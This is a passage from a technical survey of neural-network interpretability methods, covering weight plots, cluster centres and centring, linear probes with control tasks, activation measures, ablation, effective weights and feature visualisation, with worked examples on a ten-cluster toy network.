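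In the first layer, the weight vectors removed some of the information, which suggests that they resemble that layer's patterns. In higher layers they did little better than random directions. The fitted patterns did much better in all layers, but Kindermans and colleagues had derived them to satisfy this criterion, so comparing the weights with random directions is more informative. That comparison also suggests that plots of first-layer weights suffer less from the problem than plots of later-layer weights would.

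A second test replaced patches of each image with their average colour, starting with the patches that a method rated most important. The network's confidence fell fastest when the ratings came from the separate patterns for active and inactive inputs. The single linear pattern did worse than the weights themselves, so correcting with one covariance for all inputs can be worse than not correcting at all.

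### Later criticism

Kindermans and colleagues explain a whole prediction by passing the patterns backwards through all the layers, in methods called PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, replaced the last layer's weights with random ones. This only switched the sign of PatternAttribution's importance map, although that layer determines the network's prediction.

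They trace part of the problem to the covariance. Multiplying a vector by a covariance matrix turns it towards the direction in which the data vary most, so the patterns of different units become more alike. In almost all of VGG-16's layers, the largest singular value of the matrix of patterns was more than six times the second largest. A map of patterns could therefore show units gathered around one direction even when their weights are spread out.

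The correction also works less well on non-linear tasks. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) tests explanation methods on images whose relevant pixels are known. PatternNet and PatternAttribution do well on the linear task but less well on most non-linear versions, especially when the shape to be recognised can move around the image.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes approximating the network by a linear function near one input and correcting that function's weights with the covariance of nearby training data. In the paper's XOR example, the three inputs are s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The third input is a suppressor, and correcting the local weights reduces its importance from substantial to almost none.

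Their derivation uses the covariances of the whole data set, which is accurate only if the neighbourhood is wide. In a very small neighbourhood the data vary about equally in every direction, so the covariance is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the correction disappears. But a wide neighbourhood may mix regions where the network cancels different noise. Gjølbye and colleagues tune the settings on images whose relevant pixels are known, but in most real data sets they aren't known.

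## Image data: plots without known centres

Photographs and scans have no known cluster centres, so researchers need a substitute. They can use the average image of each class, the centres found by a clustering algorithm, or the average of each group of similar weight vectors. This choice partly determines which directions the network appears to learn.

### Substitutes for a centre

A class average gives one direction per label, so it can't show whether a class contains several clusters. In the ten-cluster data, a unit that points at the average of its class's five centres has a cosine of 1 with the class average. A decoupled unit, which points exactly at one centre, has a cosine of only 0.447 and would look half-trained on a plot against class averages. In the XOR data, the two clusters of each class lie opposite each other, so both class averages are zero and give no direction to compare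 the weights with.

To look for clusters within a class, researchers often use k-means, which divides the data into k groups so that points lie close to their own group's average. The researcher chooses k, and the algorithm returns k groups even if the data contain no clusters. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, applied it with k = 6 to 1,500 handwritten zeros. The six average images looked alike, but a standard test found highly significant differences between every pair. The test is misleading because it assumes the groups were chosen before anyone saw the data. If we draw 1,500 values from a single normal distribution and split them at the mean, the averages of the two halves differ by 1.6 standard deviations, or 31 standard errors, even though there is only one cluster.

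A unit that had learned the general shape of a zero would probably have similar cosines with all six of those centres on a heat map. A reader could mistake this for feature averaging, although the data had no separate clusters to average.

Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem. Chen and Witten simulated data with no true clusters, ran clustering on one part, and assigned each remaining point to a group by its nearest neighbours. The remaining points still appeared to differ between groups, because the assignment used the same positions that the test compared. Their corrected test calculates how often a difference this large would arise by chance among data sets on which k-means takes the same steps. When the groups consist of images of the digit 0, the test finds no strong evidence of a difference between most pairs.

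Choosing the right k doesn't guarantee good centres either. When Chen and Witten mixed equal numbers of 0s, 1s, 3s and 8s and set k = 4, one group was 94% 1s but another was only 62% 8s.

### Overall brightness

Class averages of raw pixels usually point in similar directions because the images share a background and a general brightness level. Suppose images have four pixels, and the averages of two classes are (4, 2, 3, 3) and (2, 4, 3, 3). The cosine between them is 0.89, although they differ in two of the four pixels. The table compares a unit that measures only brightness with a unit that separates the classes, before and after subtracting the overall average (3, 3, 3, 3).

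| Weight vector | Cosines with raw averages | Cosines with centred averages |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.97 and 0.97 | 0 and 0 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.23 and −0.23 | 1 and −1 |

Without centring, the useless unit looks almost perfectly aligned and the useful one barely aligned.

The same problem affects features inside trained networks. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) measures the average cosine between k-means centres of such features. Centring lowers it from 0.298 to −0.001 in the image network DINOv2 and from 0.362 to 0.002 in the language model Pythia-160m.

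But centring also forces a pattern onto the plot. Subtracting the mean of K class averages leaves vectors that sum to zero. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if these vectors are equally long, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1). This is −0.11 for ten classes. For two classes, as with the centred digits, it is −1, so opposite class averages are not evidence of learning. With many centres the forced value is close to zero, so the near-zero values in *Ablating Archetypes* don't show that the centres are evenly spread.

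### Fifty hidden units on pairs of classes

For real images, Shi and colleagues plot only the weight vectors, without centres. They train two-layer networks with 50 hidden units to separate 0s from 1s in MNIST (the handwritten digits), airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, and 0s from 1s in SVHN (photographed house numbers). They use ordinary random starting weights and a standard optimiser instead of the special settings in their proofs. The weights gradually form two groups on MNIST, two on CIFAR-10 and four on SVHN.

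Clear groups are unlikely to arise by chance, because random weight vectors with 784 entries typically have a cosine of only 0.04 with one another. However, the maps don't show which directions the groups point in. The direction equation from the two-class section predicts two groups, one for each sign of the readout weight, and in the digit run of Min and colleagues the units did align with a class sum. But if the images aren't centred, brightness can also contribute. In the four-pixel example, if 60% of the images belong to the first class, the average of label × input is (1.6, −0.4, 0.6, 0.6), and 42% of its squared length lies along the brightness direction (1, 1, 1, 1). Units pointing along plus and minus this average would form the same two groups on a map.

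Shi and colleagues don't explain why SVHN produces four groups. The reason may be that some house numbers are lighter than their background and others darker. After centring, a light digit would be roughly the negative of a dark one, so the data would resemble the XOR clusters, where units settle in four directions. The average image of each class would then be nearly blank, and a plot against class averages would not show the pattern. If so, the two groups with the same readout sign should point in roughly opposite directions, which would be easy to check.

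### Groups picked by hand

Shi and colleagues also plot the filters of two larger networks, versions of ResNet-18 with 128 and 256 filters in the first block instead of the standard 64. A filter is a small block of weights that an image network applies at every position of its input. The plotted filters are in deeper layers, so average images can't serve as centres. After 20 epochs of training on images of airplanes and cars, the networks' test accuracies are 95.75% and 93.8%.

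Shi and colleagues picked two tight, well-separated sets of dots by hand on the map for epoch 20. They coloured one set red and the other green, and gave the same filters the same colours on the maps for epochs 0 and 3. The sequence seems to show scattered filters gathering into two groups.

However, hindsight colouring would produce much the same sequence even if the filters had only changed places. The coloured dots are close together at epoch 20 because Shi and colleagues chose them for that, and they are scattered at epoch 0 because the starting weights are random. If the filters had only changed places, two groups of nearby dots coloured at epoch 0 would spread out as training went on.

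Shi and colleagues check the groups in the full space. In the first block of the smaller network, the average cosine between a filter and its group's centre is about 0.62 for red and 0.70 for green, and the cosine between the two centres is about −0.72. So the filters in each group are close in the full space, not just on the flat map. If a filter in this block has 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 entries, two random filters would typically have a cosine of only 0.03.

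The numbers are weaker evidence for two groups than they seem, because a filter is closer to its group's centre than to a typical member. If all filters have length 1, the average cosine between two members is about the square of their average cosine with the centre. That gives 0.38 for the red group and 0.49 for the green group, or typical angles between members of 67 and 61 degrees.

Selection can also produce such values when there are no groups. Suppose 128 filters each have half of their squared length in one shared plane, where their directions are evenly spaced around a circle, and the other half in random directions. We pick the 32 filters in one 90-degree wedge of the circle and the 32 in another wedge whose middle is 140 degrees away. Their average cosine with their own centre is 0.65, and the cosine between the centres is −0.74, close to the reported values. A shared plane would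 still be a sign of learning, since random filters don't have one, but the check can't distinguish it from two groups.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the groups are less distinct than in their simulations. They suggest this is because photographs contain more patterns to learn and the network has fewer spare filters, and they find more distinct groups in the larger network. They also treat the early gradients as stronger evidence than the groups. For the filter closest to the final green centre, they average the gradients over steps 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30. The cosines between these averages are 0.51 to 0.75 in the smaller network and 0.69 to 0.91 in the larger, so the gradients pushed this filter in a fairly consistent direction. But they chose this filter in hindsight too, and the gradients probably pushed a filter that ended near a group's centre more consistently than most. Measuring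 every filter would avoid this problem.

### A fairer test

One solution is to define the groups without looking at the final weights. In a 50-unit network, the signs of the initial readout weights define two groups before training starts. For the ResNet filters, researchers could use a fixed rule to form groups at epoch 3, then measure whether the same groups became tighter by epoch 20.

One can also compare the trained weights with randomised ones. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) divide each network's units into 12 groups, with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. They then shuffle the weights within each layer 50 times and group the units again after each shuffle. The groups are based on connections rather than shared directions, but the control is useful for both. Large networks trained on ImageNet are reliably more clustered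 than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. In small image networks, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights makes the trained weights more clustered than the initial ones, but not more clustered than shuffled copies. Comparing only epoch 0 with epoch 20 would therefore overstate how organised such a network is.

Shuffling is too easy a test for weight directions, because it would destroy the shared plane in the example above and make the evenly spaced filters look like real groups. A better control would be to draw random filters with the same covariance as the trained ones and pick groups from both sets by the same rule. Evenly spaced filters would then score about the same as the random ones, and two real groups would score higher.

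### Weights shown as pictures

Showing first-layer weights as pictures does not require known centres. The best-known examples are the 96 first-layer filters of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, large enough to show edges and patches of colour. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) warns against reading deeper filters this way, because their inputs no longer correspond to colours and have passed through non-linear steps.

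scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST* does the same for a network with 40 hidden units. After eight passes through the training data, the network reaches 95.3% test accuracy, and the code displays the weights of 16 units as 28 × 28 images on a common grey scale. According to scikit-learn, weights without visible structure may belong to units that the network never used, and very large weights may mean that regularisation was too weak or the learning rate too high. Longer training would make the pictures smoother.

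Units that the network uses can look noisy too. If a border pixel is 0 in every training image, a unit's weight on that pixel keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. As in the parity simulation, these weights lower the alignment without affecting the output for the training images. If 30% of a unit's squared length is on such pixels, its cosine with any class average can't be above 0.84.

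*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) describes a similar problem in bilinear networks, whose units multiply two weighted sums. Without regularisation, the digit patterns derived from the weights are noisy and have large values near the border, possibly because the network has overfitted to unusual images. Adding random noise to each layer's input during training removes most of these flaws, and weight decay cleans up the patterns further. Using both leaves the network's performance about the same. A follow-up, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), finds that input noise makes the patterns sparser, geometric changes to the training images blur them, and dropout (switching off random units during training) has little effect.

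The choice of loss can change how the plotted weights look just as much. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compares two linear digit classifiers, one trained with the standard cross-entropy loss and the other with a loss based on the distance between the input and each class's weight vector. Their test accuracies are 92.50% and 92.49%. The weights trained with the distance-based loss look like average digits, while the cross-entropy weights are hard to interpret.

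The weights for a digit may not look like that digit, partly because a standard classifier's predictions depend only on the differences between its ten outputs. Adding the same picture c to all ten weight vectors changes every output for an image x by the same amount, c·x, so no prediction changes. The weights for "3" can therefore contain any pattern that the other nine also contain. Neighbouring pixels are also correlated, so the best weights may cancel shared noise, as in the previous section, and look nothing like a digit.

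### Mapping hidden units by their responses

Weights on empty border pixels are one reason to compare units by their outputs instead of their weights. Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) do this with their M-PHATE method in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*. They avoid weights because these can contain information unrelated to the data, and because weight vectors in different layers have different lengths.

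1. Save the output of every hidden unit on a fixed sample of p images at each epoch.
2. For each unit and epoch, subtract the average output and divide by the standard deviation. This removes differences in scale and constant offsets, such as those from biases.
3. Connect units that have similar outputs in the same epoch, and connect each unit to itself at other epochs. The more similar the outputs, the stronger the connection.
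4. Simulate a random walk along these connections, and place points close together on the map if walks from them tend to reach the same places.

After step 2, the squared distance between two units is 2p(1 − r), where r is the correlation between their outputs. Two units with very different weights can therefore lie close together if they respond to the same images. Since all epochs share one map, rotation between snapshots isn't a problem. But the choice of sample images now matters as the choice of centres did. A unit that outputs zero on the whole sample has a standard deviation of zero, so step 2 can't give it a position, even if it responds to other images.

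Gigante and colleagues train a network with three layers of 64 units on MNIST for 300 epochs. The units make large jumps early in training and smaller ones later. In later epochs, units that respond most to the same digit begin to gather, including units from different layers.

Gigante and colleagues also measure how well the map preserves neighbours. When they compare one unit's positions across epochs, 95% of the ten nearest neighbours on the map are also among the ten nearest in the original data. When they compare different units within one epoch, only 26% are, though this is still higher than the 5% expected by chance for 192 units, the 6% for ordinary t-SNE and the 19% for the best alternative. The map is therefore much more reliable for following one unit through training than for identifying which units are similar.

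In a second experiment, networks with two layers of 400 units learn five pairs of digits one after another. When the task changes, the units of the worst-performing networks suddenly rearrange on the map. To quantify this, Gigante and colleagues cluster the units on the map before and after each change and measure how well the two groupings agree. They report that better agreement goes with lower final loss across nine combinations of task type and training method, with a correlation of magnitude 0.94. Most of this correlation comes from the three networks with the hardest task type, which have both the highest losses and the lowest agreement. The correlation recalculated from the published values for the other six is only −0.12.

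Gigante and colleagues also train eight networks with different kinds of regularisation, random labels or random pixels. The larger the gap between a network's training and validation loss, the less spread out its units tend to be on the map (rank correlation −0.98). Using only training images for the map gives −0.95, so the method could help detect memorisation without extra data. They suggest that a network memorising random labels relies on tiny differences between images, so most of its units respond to few images and look alike. The ranking is consistent with this, but eight networks with different training set-ups can't show whether more varied units cause better generalisation. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) extends the method to recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step.

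## Probes, activation measures and ablation on the ten-cluster network

Researchers map hidden units by their outputs less often than they train a classifier on those outputs, record which inputs activate each unit, or remove units and see what changes. This section compares these methods on the ten-cluster network of Li and colleagues, in which each of the ten hidden units learns the average of its class's five centres. The comparison is a worked example rather than a published experiment, and its figures for this network are calculated assuming 100 training examples in every cluster.

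### Ten random units already separate the clusters

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to measure how easily a linear classifier can predict the correct labels from each layer of a fixed network. Even untrained layers made the labels easier to predict. In an image network with random weights, the probe's error on handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% as the digits passed through the layers.

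The ten-cluster network shows why. Before training, a weight vector has a typical cosine of 0.018 with each centre, so the heat map looks blank. But the centres are 55 long, so a random weight vector of length 1 gives a product of about 1 with each centre, which is as large as the noise. Two centres then typically differ by √2 noise standard deviations in one unit. The ten units are nearly independent, so before the ReLU they separate the two centres by

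√(10 × 2) = 4.5 noise standard deviations

A threshold halfway between two such clusters would misclassify about 1% of their inputs. A probe choosing among all ten clusters should be right at least 75% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ReLU discards some of this information and lowers the typical separation to about 3.9.

The network has learned nothing at this point, but its random units pass on a small part of the separation between the centres, which are 78 noise standard deviations apart in the input. The obvious control is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, did this for a network that designs molecules and found that the untrained copy predicted every chemical property they tested essentially as well as the trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025),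 named after a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, recommends such comparisons for interpretability methods in general.

### Control tasks

A second control tests the probe instead of the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) give each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. When predicting parts of speech from the language model ELMo's representations, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real task may only reflect a greater capacity to memorise.

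Recent work still uses this control. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a non-linear probe seemed to find the colours of objects in six language models, with the right answer among its top ten predictions 82% to 88% of the time. But by the same measure, it scored 88% to 99% on the control task.

For the ten-cluster network, a control task could divide the clusters at random into two groups of five. Before training, the units are not biased toward any grouping, so a probe has the same average accuracy on the real classes and the random groups, and its selectivity is zero. After perfect averaging, the activations contain only the input's class. The probe then identifies the real classes almost perfectly but scores about 64% on a random grouping, so its selectivity is about 36 points.

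*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to the design of control tasks. These tasks give each word one random label wherever it appears, which rewards pure memorising and is unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The objection is weaker for the clusters, because both the real and the random groupings give every cluster one fixed label.

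### What a probe can find after averaging

A probe can tell the five positive clusters apart only because the five positive units have slightly different weights after training. Each unit's weights are the sum of a shared average and its own initial weights. Subtracting one unit's output from another's cancels the average and its noise, leaving only the difference due to their initial weights. Five units give four independent differences, enough to separate two clusters of the same class by about √8, or 2.8, noise standard deviations. This separation doesn't depend on how small the initial weights are compared with the average.

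In the actual run, the first training step should leave larger differences. Each untrained unit is active on a different share of each cluster, so the first update gives each unit a slightly different mixture of centres. After 100 steps these differences are only about 1% of a unit's output, but by a rough calculation they are more than ten times the noise that remains after subtraction.

To use such small differences, a probe needs weights about a hundred times larger than those that separate the two classes. A probe without regularisation could identify all ten clusters almost perfectly, while one with a strong penalty on large weights could tell only the two classes apart and would identify the correct cluster about 20% of the time. The unregularised probe would also learn almost any random grouping, so its selectivity would fall back towards zero. Hewitt and Liang likewise found that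 a suitable weight penalty makes probes more selective, but that dropout does not do so reliably.

We can also reverse the prediction and ask how much of the hidden units' variation the clusters explain. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, propose this test because random features can pass the usual probe test. In their simulation, probes recovered two hidden variables equally well from about 100 random units and from a trained network. But the variables explained only about 20% of the variation in a wide random network, compared with 78% in a trained network and 99% in one trained with weight decay.

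In the ten-cluster network, cluster identity explains about 40% of the variation in the units' outputs before training. After averaging, the class alone explains over 99%, and cluster identity adds less than 0.1%. The forward probe can still distinguish the clusters, and the reverse test shows that the difference between them is tiny. However, a reverse score can also be low because the test is linear and misses variables that the network represents along a curve.

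Something similar happens with photographs. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The last layer's outputs formed five tight groups, each containing two smaller ones that matched the original classes. A clustering algorithm recovered the smaller groups without the original labels, and a probe trained on the recovered groups reached 93% accuracy on the original ten classes. This helps with a question the CIFAR-10 heat maps left open, because it shows that an image network trained from the start on merged labels can keep the original classes apart. But Yang and colleagues did not see the smaller groups in VGG networks, and in a ResNet-18 trained on natural categories, similar classes such as bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed.

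They also prove that a two-layer network keeps clusters of the same class apart, but their activation function is cubic near zero. A cubic favours single centres, as the modified activation function does in the ten-cluster case, so the proof doesn't apply to averaged ReLU units.

### Which clusters activate each unit

An activation table has the same layout as the heat map, but each cell contains the share of a cluster's inputs that activate the unit. For a random unit without a bias, this share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so a typical untrained unit activates on more than 90% of one cluster and less than 10% of another. As with cosines, only a comparison with the initial table shows what training changed.

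If each averaged unit is scaled to output 1 at each of its five centres, the noise in its output has a standard deviation of 0.04. The unit fires on practically every input from its own class. If it has no bias, it also fires on half of the opposite class, because there its input is pure noise around zero. (In the trained network the share should be lower, perhaps 6%, because every opposite-class example that activates a unit pushes it away.) These responses are weak, so the unit's average output on that class is only 0.016. The unit would therefore appear to respond to one class when measured by average output, but to both when measured by firing rate. The monosemanticity score, which uses squared outputs, would be about 0.2, as expected for a unit that responds equally to five clusters.

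The firing rates in the activation table also depend on the bias. A bias of −0.1 would cut a unit's firing rate on the opposite class from 50% to under 1% and hardly affect its rate on its own class. A bias of −1 would also stop it from firing on half of its own class.

Many researchers look only at the inputs that activate a unit most. A S and colleagues, for example, characterise a feature by comparing the 30 molecules that activate it most with 30 that don't activate it at all. This method can make an averaged unit look specialised. Suppose one cluster has 110 training examples instead of 100, so the unit responds to it about 5% more strongly than to the other four. The heat map would show 0.47 for that cluster and 0.44 for the others, a difference that is hard to see. But among 500 new inputs from the unit's class, about 22 of the top 30 would come from that cluster, and a reader could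 easily conclude that the unit detects it.

Like the weight plot, these measures leave out the readout weights, so they can't show whether the network uses a unit's response.

### Removing units and directions

Ablation directly tests what the network uses. Each averaged unit has a readout weight of +1/5 or −1/5, so the network outputs about +1 on positive clusters and −1 on negative ones. Setting one positive unit to zero lowers the output on positive clusters to 0.8 and changes no predictions. With four of the five positive units set to zero, the output is still about 0.2, well above the noise, and the predictions are still correct. Setting the fifth to zero makes the network misclassify the whole positive class.

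Someone who removed the units one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. By contrast, removing a single unit from a decoupled network with one unit per centre makes one cluster fail.

| Change | Averaged units | Decoupled units |
|---|---|---|
| Set one positive unit to 0 | No cluster fails | Its own cluster fails |
| Set all five positive units to 0 | All positive clusters fail | All positive clusters fail |
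| Set all five to their average output | No cluster fails | No cluster fails |
| Remove the direction μ₁ from all weight vectors | Cluster 1 fails | Cluster 1 fails |

(A cluster "fails" if the network classifies fewer than half of its inputs correctly.)

In the third row, each positive unit's output is replaced by its average, which is about 0.5 because the unit outputs about 1 on half of the data and almost nothing on the rest. With all five positive units fixed at 0.5, the network outputs +0.5 on positive clusters, where the negative units output almost nothing, and −0.5 on negative clusters. The negative units can therefore classify every input as long as the positive units supply a constant. Setting the positive units to zero removes that constant too, which makes them look indispensable.

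*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats setting a unit to zero and setting it to its average output as different doses of the same intervention. The choice also matters when only one unit is ablated. In the decoupled network, setting one positive unit to its average output of about 0.1 instead of to zero would keep nearly all of its cluster on the correct side.

Removing a direction, as in the last row, tests something different from removing a unit. Both networks need μ₁ to classify cluster 1, so removing it can't distinguish them. All five positive units contain μ₁ in the averaged network, but only one does in the decoupled network. Seeing that difference requires the first row or a weight plot.

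### Redundancy in larger networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for cases in which several parts of a network could each produce the behaviour without the others. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes one such case, a group of six units that helps a language model put "an" before a vowel. Removing any one of the six, even the one with the strongest effect by itself, barely changes the predictions. But in another group, which copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing one particular unit raises the measured change in the predictions from 0.05 to 7.37. Removing a single unit can therefore sometimes identify a critical one, but a null result is weak evidence that a unit is unimportant until someone has removed the likely substitutes too.

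One way to test for redundancy is to remove several components together and divide the effect by the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. In Geneformer, a model of gene activity, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ratios of 0.74 for pairs of features and 0.59 for triples, and interprets them as a sign of overlapping information. The same test would show no redundancy among the averaged units. Removing each unit lowers the output by exactly 0.2, so the ratio is 1, even though four of the five units are unnecessary for correct predictions.

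In deeper networks, later layers can also partly compensate for a removal, which researchers call self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components by removing the main ones first and then checking which other removals have become more damaging. A network with one hidden layer can't repair itself this way because no hidden unit receives another's output, so its redundancy comes entirely from units that were already doing the same job.

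### How often probes and ablations agree

Removing μ₁ from the averaged network also shows how far a probe's results can differ from the network's own output. Before the removal, the network classifies cluster 1 correctly, but a regularised probe can't distinguish it from the other positive clusters. Afterwards, the network misclassifies most of cluster 1, but a probe can identify it almost perfectly because it is now the only cluster that barely activates any of the ten units.

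Probes and interventions on trained models can disagree in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects. They copied hidden outputs from one image's run into another's and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the middle layers, copying the outputs at an object's position could change the predicted count, even though a probe recovered the count poorly from those outputs. In the final layers, a probe could recover the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying had no effect. Their images contain only black squares and rectangles on a grid, so it is unclear how common such mismatches are elsewhere.

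Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They split the model's activations into thousands of learned features and ranked the features in two ways, by how well they aligned with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

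Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 features at a time. Removing features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers, removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Part of the gap between the first two figures is expected, because the shared features were chosen for their influence on the answer. In repeated runs with slightly larger sets, the gap was smaller (10.5% against 5.9%). The probe-only features still had several times the effect of random ones, so the probe carried some information about what the model uses.

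Features selected by both their activity and their alignment with the probe's weights changed 17.6% of the answers, nearly three times as many as features selected by alignment alone. Activity matters because a probe can put huge weights on differences that hardly vary, as the averaged units show.

If ablating a direction doesn't change a model's behaviour, the model may still be using the same information from other directions. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), removing one direction from a model's activations left the information fully decodable from the others. Training a new probe after the ablation shows whether the information is gone.

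| Tool | Question it answers | Data or labels needed | Typical false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight plot | Which input directions do the weights point in? | Saved weights and reference directions | Units with no visible alignment carry no information about the clusters |
| Linear probe | Can a linear classifier read a property from the outputs? | Labelled inputs, an untrained copy and a control task | The network learned, or uses, whatever the probe can read |
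| Activation measure | Which inputs activate a unit, and how strongly? | Inputs with cluster labels, and the initial weights for comparison | A unit that fires on a cluster helps to classify it |
| Removing a unit | Does the output change without this unit? | Inputs, a replacement value, and labels to measure accuracy | A unit is unused because removing it changes nothing |
| Removing a direction | Does the output depend on this direction? | Inputs and a reference direction | The network has a separate unit for that direction |

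## Methods for deeper layers and language models

Probes and ablation work at any depth, but the weight plot works only in the first layer. A second-layer weight vector has one entry for each first-layer unit, so its meaning depends on what those units currently respond to. Suppose a second-layer unit has weights (1, 0) on two first-layer units. If the first of those units switches from responding to centre A to responding to centre B during training, the second-layer unit does too, but a plot of its own weights shows no change.

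In a language model, even the inputs provide no obvious reference for plotting the weights. The model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each token with a vector that itself changes during training, and nobody has a list of cluster centres for text. In many of these models, every layer also adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that this stream has no special coordinates. Rotating it, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, leaves the computation unchanged, so a single coordinate need not mean anything.

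Researchers can use several methods in place of the weight plot. Like the plot, each needs something to compare its results with and a baseline from an untrained or randomised network.

### Effective weights

For any one input, a ReLU unit either passes its weighted sum on unchanged or outputs zero. We can therefore drop the inactive units and multiply the remaining weights of all the layers together. In a network without biases, this gives

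W_eff(x) = D_L W_L ⋯ D₂W₂ D₁W₁

where W_l holds the weights of layer l, and D_l is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that x activates and a 0 for every other unit. The network's output at x is exactly W_eff(x)x. Each row of this matrix has as many entries as the input, so we can compare it with class averages or cluster centres, just like a first-layer weight vector. Each row is also the gradient of one output, the quantity from which Recursive Feature Machines build their matrix.

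Ye (2025), in *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens*, computed these matrices for 1,000 handwritten test digits, using a network with three bias-free layers below a linear classifier. Ye flattened each matrix into a vector and mapped the vectors with t-SNE, so each dot represents an image instead of a hidden unit. Before training, the 0s and 6s are already somewhat separate from the other digits, the 4s, 7s and 9s overlap, and the 1s fall into separate groups. After training, most digits occupy their own region.

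Some of this early structure is expected, because effective weights depend on the input only through which units it activates. A random first-layer unit is in the same state, on or off, for two images at an angle of θ degrees with probability 1 − θ/180, which is 86% for a cosine of 0.9 and 67% for a cosine of 0.5. Similar images therefore have similar effective weights even before training. Ye gives no numerical measure of the separation. Comparing distances within and between classes at both times would show how much training added.

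The 1s remain split after training, and Ye suggests that the network keeps specialised processing for different ways of writing the digit. But the split was there before training, so training may not have created it.

A network can also classify inputs correctly when their classes overlap on such a map. The ten-cluster averaging network computes ReLU(S₊·x) − ReLU(S₋·x), where S₊ and S₋ are the sums of each class's centres, and noise alone activates the opposite class's term half the time. The effective weights are therefore S₊ for half of the positive inputs, −S₋ for half of the negative inputs, and S₊ − S₋ for the remaining half of each class. The network classifies almost every input correctly even though these remaining inputs have the same effective weights in both classes.

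The formula applies to few modern networks. Biases add an offset that depends on the input, normalisation layers make the formula invalid, and smooth activation functions such as GELU allow only a local approximation. Language models commonly use normalisation and smooth activations.

### Feature visualisation

One can search for the input that activates a unit most instead of reading the unit's weights. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the basic procedure. It keeps the network fixed, computes how the unit's output changes with each entry of the input, moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the output, and repeats. The search usually finds only a local maximum, and the result depends on the step size and when the search stops.

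For a first-layer unit, this reproduces the weight plot. The output rises fastest along w, so among inputs of a given length the best one points exactly along w. In deeper layers the best input can mislead. Suppose a second-layer unit adds up the outputs of five first-layer units, each aligned with one cluster centre:

g(x) = ReLU(μ₁·x) + … + ReLU(μ₅·x)

Each centre gives g = d, but an input of the same length along the average of the five gives 2.24d, by the same calculation as for ordinary ReLU units in the ten-cluster case. The search would therefore favour a blend of all five centres, which never occurs in the data. A first-layer unit that had learned the average would produce the same picture, so we can't tell from the picture whether the layer below shows feature averaging or feature decoupling.

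*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) found that someone with control over the network can manipulate such pictures arbitrarily, and that networks process them very differently from natural images. It also proved that the pictures are reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network, for instance that its function is linear plus a constant and has few inputs.

Newer methods are designed to produce more natural-looking pictures. *VITAL* (2025) tests such pictures with a zero-shot classifier, which matches images to class names without training on those classes. The classifier identifies the right class for 69.11% of real ImageNet photographs but only 12.87% of the pictures that MACO, an existing method, generates for the same kind of classes. *VITAL*'s pictures contain fewer repeated patterns, though all the methods still have trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

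A method that favours natural-looking images can add structure that the unit doesn't respond to, so a recognisable picture may be inaccurate. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would show how much structure comes from the method. The search is harder for language models because tokens are discrete, and a small step away from one token usually doesn't lead to another.

### Superposition

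The methods so far describe a unit by a single direction or picture, but a layer may represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Here a feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French".

Two coordinates can hold three features if the feature directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the hidden vector's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so a later layer can read the feature without error. When the first two features are present, their dot products are both 0.5 instead of 1, and when all three are present they cancel out, so the scheme works only if features rarely occur together.

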